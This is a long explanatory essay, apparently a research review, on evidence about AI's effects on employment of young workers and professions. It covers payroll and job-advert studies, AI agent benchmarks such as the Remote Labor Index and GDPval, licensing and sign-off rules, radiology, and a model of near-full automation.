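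Employment of young software developers might have fallen only because technology companies were in trouble. To allow for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers in the same firm in the same month, so that a hiring cut affecting all of a firm's jobs equally would not change the result. Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed, while experienced workers showed no clear change. The method cannot account for a shock that affects some jobs in a firm more than others, such as a retailer postponing a software project but keeping its shops open.

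The gap has since grown. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, extended the records to June 2026. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grown by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. This calculation does not account for what was happening at each firm. Estimates that do account for it still show a gap, but they now depend more on how the analysis is set up, so the original estimate of 16 per cent is less certain than it was.

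Most of the shortfall came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. It appeared mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and employment held steady or rose where people mostly work alongside it. Young workers also lost ground in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on practice.

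The payroll sample does not represent the whole economy. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, it covers about 25,000 firms that have used ADP for five years, so it leaves out new firms and firms that closed. The gap is also larger in this sample than in national surveys.

A study of 22-to-25-year-olds includes new accountants, paralegals and clerks but hardly any lawyers or doctors, because few Americans finish law school before 25 or medical school before 26.

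### Interest rates and other causes

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the decline began too early for AI to have caused it. Almost half of the fall among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI offered a version of ChatGPT with the security guarantees companies wanted. Job adverts for the most exposed fifth of occupations had peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in 40 years that March. About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which Iscenko and Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

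A general hiring freeze could appear to target young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The people who were 22, 23 and 24 are now 23, 24 and 25, and nobody has replaced the 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. In the adverts studied, which run to August 2025, junior and senior vacancies fell roughly in parallel.

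Both economists work for Google, which sells AI and has an interest in avoiding blame for graduate unemployment, but their point about timing is sound. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) largely accept it in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. When they compare workers within firms, the decline becomes statistically clear only in 2024, and they attribute the earlier fall at least partly to other causes. They are less persuaded by the argument about interest rates. In the data they could find, the occupations most exposed to AI were on average less sensitive to rates, as construction is highly sensitive and barely exposed. However, those data use broad occupational groups and do not separate young workers from older ones.

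The ageing argument also weakens with time. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were 18 to 21 in mid-2022, so few could have been affected by that spring's freeze on graduate jobs. Their shortfall must come mostly from weak hiring since then, and the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked. Rates could still be part of the reason, since they remained higher than before the pandemic, but a shock in 2022 cannot explain a gap that grew in 2026 unless something prolonged its effects.

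Young workers also fall behind older ones in ordinary downturns. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government records of employment by industry and state. They calculated how far young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen behind their employment in other industries, then subtracted the same figure for workers aged 35 to 44. By late 2025 the gap was about 16 per cent. The same classification of industries gave gaps of about 15 per cent around the 2001 recession and 18 per cent around the 2008–09 recession, before generative AI existed.

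In the earlier episodes, exposed industries also shed older workers, but this time older workers' employment held up. This is consistent with a technology that replaces beginners and helps their seniors, but also with employers who stop recruiting and keep their existing staff. In Meng and Chen's second source, a monthly household survey, the gap was 12 per cent in national totals. When they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, it shrank to 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

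Over-hiring during the pandemic explains the decline less well for young workers than for others. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the later decline took them below it.

Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause of weaker junior hiring. Beginners learn less when their colleagues are at home, which gives employers a reason to prefer experienced staff. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs AI can help with. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Lambert and Schindler found the link between AI and weaker junior hiring faded once they considered both causes together. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remained after a similar adjustment. It shrank when they accounted for education, so some of it may reflect a poor market for graduates in general.

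Most of the decline before 2024 probably had causes other than AI. AI is a more plausible cause of the widening since then, but the adjustments needed to measure its effect give unstable results.

### Firms that adopted AI

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from Denmark's central bank, links the national statistics office's survey of companies' AI use to a register of every wage payment in the country. It compares firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with non-adopters in the same industry. Adopters were larger than other firms and employed more graduates, so a simple comparison would mislead. The paper instead projects each firm's employment forward from its path in 2021 and 2022, then compares how far adopters and non-adopters later departed from their projections.

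Employment at firms that adopted generative AI was about 6 per cent below trend after two years and about 11 per cent below by late 2025, relative to non-adopters. Firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff accounted for the whole gap. Their employment was about 15 per cent below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The smaller firms hired fewer people but did not lay off more. Across all adopters, the number of workers with under two years' service fell about 24 per cent below trend. Employment fell 25 per cent below trend in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations. Wages did not change.

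Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference, because a firm may adopt AI and decide to stay small as part of one plan. The projected path is also doubtful because 2021 and 2022 were years of recovery from the pandemic. If a firm grew by 4 per cent a year then and would have slowed to 1 per cent anyway, it would be about 8 per cent below its projected path after three years, even if AI had no effect. This would bias the result only if adopters slowed more than comparable firms, but it would produce a steadily widening gap like the one they found. The concentration of the gap in exposed occupations is better evidence that AI played a part.

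The finding seems to contradict Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no difference in employment at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Their records stop at the end of 2024, before much of the gap had opened, and they counted a workplace as an adopter if the employer encouraged chatbot use. The effect was also too small to detect in coarser data. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the plausible range was from an 8 per cent fall to a 5 per cent rise.

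Evidence from American companies that buy AI points the other way. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, cites a study of customers of Ramp, which manages company spending. Employment at firms that bought AI grew by 10 per cent in the following two years, mainly because of growth at the firms that spent most per employee. However, Ramp's customers lean towards technology companies, and firms that spend heavily on new software often expect to grow anyway.

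A third approach is to study multinationals. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, assembled 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records from 41 countries, and inferred that a company had adopted AI when it advertised jobs that involved using it. They then compared the company's foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. This helps because an office in Spain may take up AI when its parent does, regardless of business conditions there.

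The junior share of staff fell at the affiliates of adopters, mainly because they employed more senior people. The estimates also weakly suggest modest growth in total employment. If an office with 40 juniors and 60 seniors adds ten seniors, the junior share falls from 40 to 36 per cent although no junior post has gone. Cutting six juniors instead would produce the same share. The share alone does not show which happened, though the difference matters to graduates looking for work.

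Firm size may explain the apparent conflict between the Danish and multinational results. Large Danish firms that adopted AI did not shrink either, although they moved staff out of exposed occupations. A company with thousands of employees can use the time AI saves to work on its backlog of projects, while a firm of eight people that was about to hire a ninth may find that it can manage without one.

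Rost and Stephany surveyed 1,435 German firms, including tax consultancies, in mid-2026. Managers expected AI to reduce hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a significantly larger reduction for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would plan to hire fewer beginners and more experienced staff.

The survey also included an experiment in which managers imagined needing extra capacity over a long period. A random half read that the work was standardised, and the rest read that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. The choice therefore depends more on the work a junior does than on being junior. These answers describe intentions, which managers may not follow when a real vacancy arises.

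### What the adverts ask for

Employers can also keep hiring but change the job. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) measured this in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, using a sample of 9.4 million American job adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advert and judge whether AI could substantially shorten them, which gave each advert an exposure score. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

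A bank can lower the average exposure of its adverts by advertising fewer analyst posts, or by advertising just as many but asking analysts to meet clients instead of compiling spreadsheets. From the third quarter of 2023, changes in which jobs firms advertised accounted for 52 per cent of the decline in exposure, and changes in the content of similar jobs for 39.5 per cent. The rest came from the two happening together. For senior posts, about 71 per cent came from which jobs firms advertised. For junior posts, the split was more even.

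The study cannot show that AI caused the changes. Exposure peaked before ChatGPT, at about the same time as adverts in exposed occupations, so part of the shift between jobs may reflect the same fall in technology and finance hiring that Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute to interest rates. Adverts also record what employers ask for, which can differ from what new recruits do.

### Why national figures show so little

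In 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption to total employment in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025). EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment. Similarly, SIEPR's figures show that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth.

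These findings are compatible with a large gap among young workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of the ADP sample in November 2022, and the two most exposed groups of occupations held about two-thirds of all workers in the sample. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, a 19 per cent shortfall of them in those two groups would equal about 0.9 per cent of total employment in the sample, built up over three and a half years. Growth among older workers could easily hide that. Unemployment figures also don't count a graduate who wanted an analyst's job and took one in a shop.

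*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that follows new graduates by how exposed they are to AI, reports that initial employment among the most exposed fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The payroll study found almost no change in pay, but it measured salaries within occupations, so it would not show a loss for people who would have become analysts but earn less in other jobs.

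In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers concluded that the shortfall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

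The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million is the gap between the roughly 31.9 million white-collar workers employers had and the 33.4 million projected from the old trend. That gap disappears if underlying growth after 2019 was, for any reason, about 0.7 percentage points a year slower than before. The report lists higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

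Its figures on beginners are more modest. In industries where AI is widespread, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while it barely changed across the wider economy. If the average had been 20 per cent, the share would now be between 18.4 and 19.4 per cent. *Frozen job ladder*, from the bank RBC, describes the same tendency, finding that firms are giving priority to experienced staff rather than cutting junior posts.

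### How beginners become experts

Even a small fall in recruitment can matter later, because beginners have traditionally done routine work in exchange for training. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models this exchange, with people starting as novices and later becoming experts. Experts' knowledge is tacit, meaning they cannot fully write it down, so novices learn it by working beside them. Novices have only their labour to offer, and they accept lower pay in return for a better teacher.

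Suppose a trainee earns $60,000 a year and does routine work worth $60,000 to the firm, so the firm gives up only its experts' time to provide the training. If software can do the same work for $5,000 a year, employing the trainee costs $55,000 a year more than the work is worth, or $165,000 over three years. The firm recovers that money only if the trainee stays, and a rival can hire the newly trained professional without having paid for the training. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave training to other firms, even though all of them want the profession to train people.

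The shortage of experienced professionals takes a long time to appear. A profession might recruit 100 people a year, who spend 5 years as juniors and 35 as experienced professionals. If it cut recruitment by 19 per cent, to match the gap in the payroll data, its number of experienced professionals would stay at 3,500 for five years and then fall by 19 a year.

| Years after the cut | Juniors | Experienced professionals | Total |
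|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 3,500 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 405 | 3,500 | 3,905 |
| 10 | 405 | 3,405 | 3,810 |
| 20 | 405 | 3,215 | 3,620 |
| 40 | 405 | 2,835 | 3,240 |

After five years the profession has lost about 2 per cent of its members, but none of its experienced ones. Once firms notice that good people are hard to find, replacing them takes at least another five years. Whether this is a problem depends on how much work remains for experienced people. If AI has also reduced the need for them by a fifth, the profession has shrunk to the right size.

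Nobody can yet observe the outcome, because people who started work after ChatGPT's release have at most about four years' experience. The evidence on how AI affects learning is indirect and mixed. The trial with Minnesota law students was reassuring about one assignment, while the colonoscopy study suggested that even trained doctors lose a skill they stop practising. In a call centre study that SIEPR cites, an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average and by 30 per cent among novices and less skilled staff. A tool that passes on good practice might shorten an apprenticeship, but the study measured people while they were using the tool, so it does not show what they had learned.

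Using AI well also takes judgement that beginners may lack. When researchers gave an AI assistant to entrepreneurs in Kenya, the weaker ones had lower revenue and profit than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they more often followed generic advice that did not suit their business.

SIEPR cites evidence that hiring in jobs people can do from home shifted towards experienced workers after the pandemic. If firms recruited fewer beginners because remote work made them harder to teach, they may do the same when beginners' routine work no longer covers the cost of teaching them.

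Employers could instead design entry-level jobs around AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a hypothetical path for call centres in which a new worker moves on to difficult cases, then to judging the quality of answers and designing the AI's conversations. Trainees would learn by correcting the AI's work instead of doing routine work by hand. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for such a path or just hire fewer people. In an accounting firm, the equivalent would be a graduate who reviews the software's classifications from the first week. However, junior staff in Choi and Xie's study were more likely to accept doubtful suggestions.

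Rost and Stephany cite a study of software jobs which found that junior vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, and that employers asked for more experience, problem-solving and communication in the junior posts that remained. Applicants would then need skills that people used to learn in those posts.

The hiring of new doctors is partly protected because Medicare pays for most American residency places, regardless of how much a resident's routine work is worth. Law and accounting firms have to pay for their own trainees.

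## Whether the pattern holds when AI can do most of the job

Most of the evidence on pay, headcount and hiring comes from tools that do part of a professional's work. The case that professions will also survive tools that do most of it rests largely on the many failed forecasts that machines would eliminate occupations. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* describes how Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would reduce her subjects to beggars. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years.

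The argument is that earlier tools took over a few of an occupation's tasks, spread over decades, and left others, some of them new, that only people could do. Occupations therefore had both the work and the time to adapt, and professions will adapt again if AI is a tool of the same kind. Some of the failed forecasts don't help in judging how closely AI resembles the earlier tools. Simon was wrong about when the machines would arrive, so his mistake isn't evidence of what happens to jobs once they do.

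### Whole projects from start to finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether AI can do a whole piece of paid work. It uses 240 freelance projects, most of which professionals had already done for clients. Each has a written brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average and paid a median of $200. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step work using software, receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare the two versions, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's version is accepted.

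In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects, or six. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The agents in that round had up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent criticised their work before they submitted it, so some of the improvement came from the way the agents were run. In November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for the model of that name, about twice the next-highest score in its table.

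The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or doing anything physical. Its projects come from fields such as 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis, so it is only indirect evidence about whether AI can write a tax opinion or make a diagnosis. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that had taken a professional longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

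To see what these rates could mean for employment, suppose a client tries the agent on every project, spends an hour checking the result and hires a freelancer whenever it falls short. At an acceptance rate of 2.5 per cent, a project takes an average of 29.2 hours of human time (1 + 0.975 × 28.9), slightly more than the 28.9 hours it takes without the agent. At 41.3 per cent it takes 18 hours, a saving of 38 per cent. The saving would be smaller if the accepted projects were mostly cheap ones, as in 2025, when the six accepted earned only 1.2 per cent of the money on offer.

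If project prices fell in line with those hours, the demand formula would give about a fifth fewer freelancers with an elasticity of 0.5 and about a quarter more with 1.5. So an agent that completes four projects in ten does not by itself break the historical pattern. If it completed nine in ten, the number of freelancers would fall by 63 per cent with the lower elasticity and almost triple with the higher one. But the price would have fallen by 87 per cent, and in cotton, steel and cars the elasticity did not stay above 1 through a fall of that size.

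### Professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval test is closer to the work of lawyers and accountants. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and auditors, and registered nurses. Professionals wrote the tasks from real work such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. A task takes an expert about seven hours, according to the test's paper, *GDPval* (2025). Experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

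In September 2025 the best model did as well as the professional or better in just under half of the tasks. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 did so in 84.9 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Newer models have since overtaken it, but the later published results mostly compare models with each other rather than with professionals. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored 254 points above GPT-5.5 on a version of the test run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. On the usual scale for such ratings, judges would prefer its work to GPT-5.5's about four times in five. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in November.

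GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9 per cent of GDPval tasks but completed only 6.3 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary documents, and the model gets one attempt. As OpenAI acknowledges, a lawyer may first have to talk to the client to find out whether a brief is the right document. A whole legal matter involves the same kind of work as GDPval, but like a Remote Labor Index project, it has many parts that all have to be right. That may be why the leading model fully completed only about a quarter of matters in the October 2026 legal test.

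These results undermine the assumption that tools do only a few tasks. AI now does most of the tasks professionals were tested on when someone has already defined and documented the work. The share of a job this covers depends on how much defining and checking remains, and on who does it.

### Expertise without the profession

Richard Susskind, an adviser on legal technology, and his son Daniel, an economist, argue in *The Future of the Professions* (2015) that the remaining work need not stay with the profession. In their account, professions exist because nobody can master all the law or medicine they need, and expertise used to be available only from trained people and their books. Society therefore gave each profession exclusive rights over certain work in return for keeping up its standards. This arrangement becomes harder to justify once software can store and apply expertise.

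The Susskinds expect professional work to break up into its component tasks. Each task goes to the cheapest option that can do it well enough, which might be a less qualified worker, an office abroad, a program or the client. They argue that clients want a settled dispute or a correct tax return and don't particularly want to hire a lawyer or an accountant. Their examples included eBay, which was resolving about 60 million disputes a year, mostly without lawyers, and the tens of millions of Americans who filed their taxes with software.

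The Susskinds and Autor disagree mainly about why a job's tasks belong together. In the O-ring model, they belong together because a failure in one ruins the rest. Garicano, Li and Wu's idea of strong bundles is similar. The Susskinds think the tasks were bundled mainly because of how expertise used to be stored. If they are right, a better tool doesn't have to do everything a professional does, because someone will redesign the service around what it can do, as banks did when phones made the branch unnecessary for many customers.

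The United States has more lawyers and more accounting jobs than in 2015, which is fair evidence for the Susskinds' critics. But the Susskinds expected the change to take decades, and the recent rise in people representing themselves in federal civil cases fits their account. Their case looks strongest for services that individuals rarely buy and struggle to afford, and weakest for a company's long relationship with its lawyers or auditors.

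### New tasks and the pace of change

Another reassurance from history is that new tasks appear. Mazeika and colleagues argue that workers could move to new tasks because the tools were narrow. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but could not do the other work those people learned. An AI with general cognitive skills could learn the new work too. Daniel Susskind, in *A World Without Work* (2020), calls the belief that people will always be better placed to do the new tasks the "superiority assumption".

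The July round of the Remote Labor Index offers evidence on both sides. AI was supposed to create new tasks for people, such as criticising an agent's output, but the researchers gave that task to another agent, and the results improved. They also built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator and the 3D model it was meant to show was crude. Spotting this required opening the 3D file in the right software. People still had to make the final judgement in July 2026, but nothing suggests that it must remain a human task.

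The pace is also different. AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months. Firms change much more slowly than test scores, but professions also adjust slowly, mainly through recruitment. The profession in the earlier example, with 4,000 members and 100 recruits a year, would shrink by only 2.5 per cent a year if it stopped recruiting. If AI removed 40 per cent of the work over five years, retirements alone would take 16 years to cut the profession by the same share. The rest of the adjustment would have to come through dismissals, lower pay or new demand.

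*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) finds signs that agents affect hiring in a way general AI use does not. Tsyvinski combines 34.8 million job adverts from American public companies with records of weekly AI use, and treats a company as exposed to agents if its share price tended to move with total agent use. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure went with 2.1 per cent lower growth in job adverts over the next six months and 3.2 per cent over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, which made agents much more capable, the six-month gap was 4.7 per cent. The gap was concentrated in non-senior jobs, and broad AI use made no significant difference after accounting for agents.

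Share prices reflect what investors expect, so the measure may also pick up companies whose prospects were poor for other reasons. Job adverts also don't directly measure employment. Still, the contrast between agents and general AI use is what one would expect if tools that complete whole pieces of work affect jobs differently from tools that assist.

### Relative advantage and clients who want a person

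Even an AI that does every task better than a professional might leave the professional with work. Suppose an hour of computing produces legal research worth $500 or client interviews worth $60, while an hour of a lawyer's time produces research worth $50 or interviews worth $45. While computing is so scarce that research can use all of it, each hour spent on interviews gives up $500 of research for $60 of interviews. The lawyer therefore keeps the interviews, where their disadvantage is smaller.

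The protection lasts only while computing is scarce. Once there is enough for all the research anyone wants, and an extra hour of computing costs $20, a client can buy $60 worth of interviews for $20. The lawyer's hour yields three-quarters as much, so the lawyer can charge no more than $15 for it. In general, when AI can do a task, a person can earn no more for doing it than the cost of the computing AI would need to do the same work.

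Estimates of how much AI saves differ. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each project, while half of the projects had paid the professional $200 or less, so the cheaper projects offered little saving. On GDPval tasks, OpenAI estimated that its models cost about a hundredth as much as an expert, not counting the time people spend on instructions and checking. Prices are also falling. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input to Fable 5.2, down from $10 for the previous version.

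Some clients will also want a person even when the software is as good. A patient may want a doctor to deliver a serious diagnosis, and someone facing prison may want a lawyer to represent them in court. This preference protects those tasks more than it protects whole jobs. If doctors were left with only the conversations that patients insist on having with a human, far fewer doctors would be needed, unless cheaper care led patients to have many more of those conversations. Many people also cannot afford a human professional, even if they would prefer one.

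### Signatures and their exceptions

Sign-off requirements are a firmer barrier, but they cover only part of professional work. In American federal courts, a lawyer must sign every document filed for a client, certifying that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A person can sign their own papers, but a company generally has to appear through a lawyer. Outside court, state rules stop unlicensed people from selling legal advice about a particular case, but they don't stop a company's own staff from drafting a contract with AI.

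In accounting, the law protects the auditor's role. American public companies must have their annual accounts audited by an independent registered firm. A named partner takes responsibility for the audit, and a reviewer from outside the audit team must approve the work before the firm issues its opinion. No comparable rule covers bookkeeping, payroll or budgeting, and people can file their own tax returns with software.

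Of the three professions, medicine has the most barriers to replacing people with AI. State law reserves diagnosis and prescribing for licensed clinicians, the FDA approves software for particular users and purposes, and insurers often pay only for a clinician's work. A clinician who relies on a faulty tool may also face a malpractice claim.

Like Medicare's rule on reading scans, these rules don't set how long the professional must spend. Suppose the law requires a lawyer to approve each of 10,000 documents a year. If lawyers spend five hours writing each one, the work takes about 28 lawyers, each working 1,800 hours a year. If AI writes the documents and a lawyer spends half an hour checking each one, it takes about three. The rule keeps the number above zero, and liability gives the remaining lawyers a reason not to rush.

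Regulators have also begun to let software act without a professional approving each case. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover debts through the small claims court. The client approves each step, the system may not propose case law, and named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding drugs such as painkillers and treatments for attention disorders. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software handled that class alone. The European certificate for Vara's mammogram software, issued in September 2026, follows the same approach.

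All three exceptions cover routine, high-volume work, and in each a person or company is still responsible for the results. Professionals supervise a system instead of approving every case, so one person can oversee thousands of cases. Such exceptions are most attractive where professionals are scarce or cost too much for the sums at stake, and the existing rules protect the fewest jobs in those areas. Professional bodies have reasons to resist the spread of these exceptions, as American radiologists' organisations have done. A sign-off requirement is therefore better seen as a delay, and its length depends on politics and the safety record of the early exceptions.

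### What radiology can and cannot show

These rules complicate the best-known example of a profession surviving AI, which is radiology. Chicago Booth Review, like many others, uses it to show that automating a task need not replace a job, but hospitals have never been free to replace radiologists with AI. They may legally use very few AI imaging products without a radiologist or another clinician interpreting the result, and a hospital that dropped its radiologists would also lose insurance payments and risk lawsuits. The growth in the number of radiologists therefore shows what happens when AI assists a profession, but not what would happen if hospitals could replace radiologists with AI.

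However, the rules may reflect the quality of the tools. Regulators might refuse to let software read scans alone because it is not yet safe enough, in which case the survival of radiologists is some evidence of AI's limits. The FDA will approve independent software for a narrow purpose, as it did in 2018 when it allowed a system to screen diabetic patients for eye disease without a specialist interpreting the images. This explanation is more plausible for the early years, when the tools were weaker, than for screening mammography. The Swedish trial used one reader instead of two for most women without evidence of harm, and the remaining barrier there in most countries is guidelines and payment rules.

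The shortage of radiologists limits the lesson further, because their headcount would look much the same if AI had already reduced demand a little.

Radiology is a reasonable guide to other work that requires a signature and has restricted entry, such as auditing public companies or performing surgery. It is a poor guide to bookkeeping, document review, tax preparation and translation, where employers can replace people as soon as the software is good enough. Medical transcription is a closer comparison for those occupations, because no rule required employers to keep transcriptionists.

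### Near full automation

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out what happens to jobs as AI approaches the ability to do everything. Let β be the share of all tasks that AI does. A job has τ core tasks and still needs a person if AI cannot do at least one of them. If AI's abilities are spread across tasks at random, the chance that it can do all of them is β^τ, so the share of such jobs that still need a person is

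1 − β^τ

For jobs with ten core tasks, the share that survive is 99.9 per cent when AI does half of all tasks and still 89 per cent when it does four-fifths. A researcher studying such an economy would see tasks disappearing everywhere but hardly any jobs disappearing, and might conclude that automation does not eliminate occupations. The share then falls quickly, to 65 per cent when AI does 90 per cent of tasks and 10 per cent when it does 99 per cent. In this model, the historical pattern would appear early on whether or not a collapse came later.

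Pay can move the other way. Near full automation, total labour income is roughly proportional to

(1 − β) × g

where g combines how much AI raises the productivity of the remaining human work with the effect of having more capital and more AI to work alongside. The number of jobs that need a person is also roughly proportional to (1 − β). When one is divided by the other, (1 − β) cancels, and income per remaining job depends on g alone. If g grows, but more slowly than (1 − β) shrinks, total labour income falls towards zero while the people who still have jobs earn more and more.

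The table shows a hypothetical case in which each job has ten core tasks, income starts at 100, and g grows by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) each time the share of tasks left to people falls by 90%.

| Share of tasks AI does | Jobs that still need a person | Total labour income | Income per remaining job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 100 | 100 |
| 99% | 10% | 32 | 215 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10 | 654 |

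Rising pay among those still employed is therefore compatible with the loss of nearly every job. In the O-ring model, higher pay for the remaining tasks is a sign that AI complements the worker. AI does complement the professionals who keep their jobs, but their pay doesn't show how many others have left.

Several of the model's simplifications could change the timing. AI tends to take over neighbouring tasks together, so some jobs would lose all their tasks earlier than if tasks were automated at random, and others later. The model also assumes that a job stays full-time as long as one task remains. A firm with ten professionals who each had one task left would probably give all ten tasks to one person, which would reduce headcount sooner. The model also leaves out new kinds of job, which would keep headcount higher as long as AI could not do them.

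The rise in income per job also depends on who can compete for the remaining jobs. Edhan and Hellman point out that if the number of people who want work stays the same while total labour income collapses, average income per person falls towards zero, even as income per remaining job rises. The remaining workers can earn six times as much only if something keeps the others from offering to do the work for less. Scarce skill could do that, and so could a licence, which would protect a small group of professionals from competition with their former colleagues.
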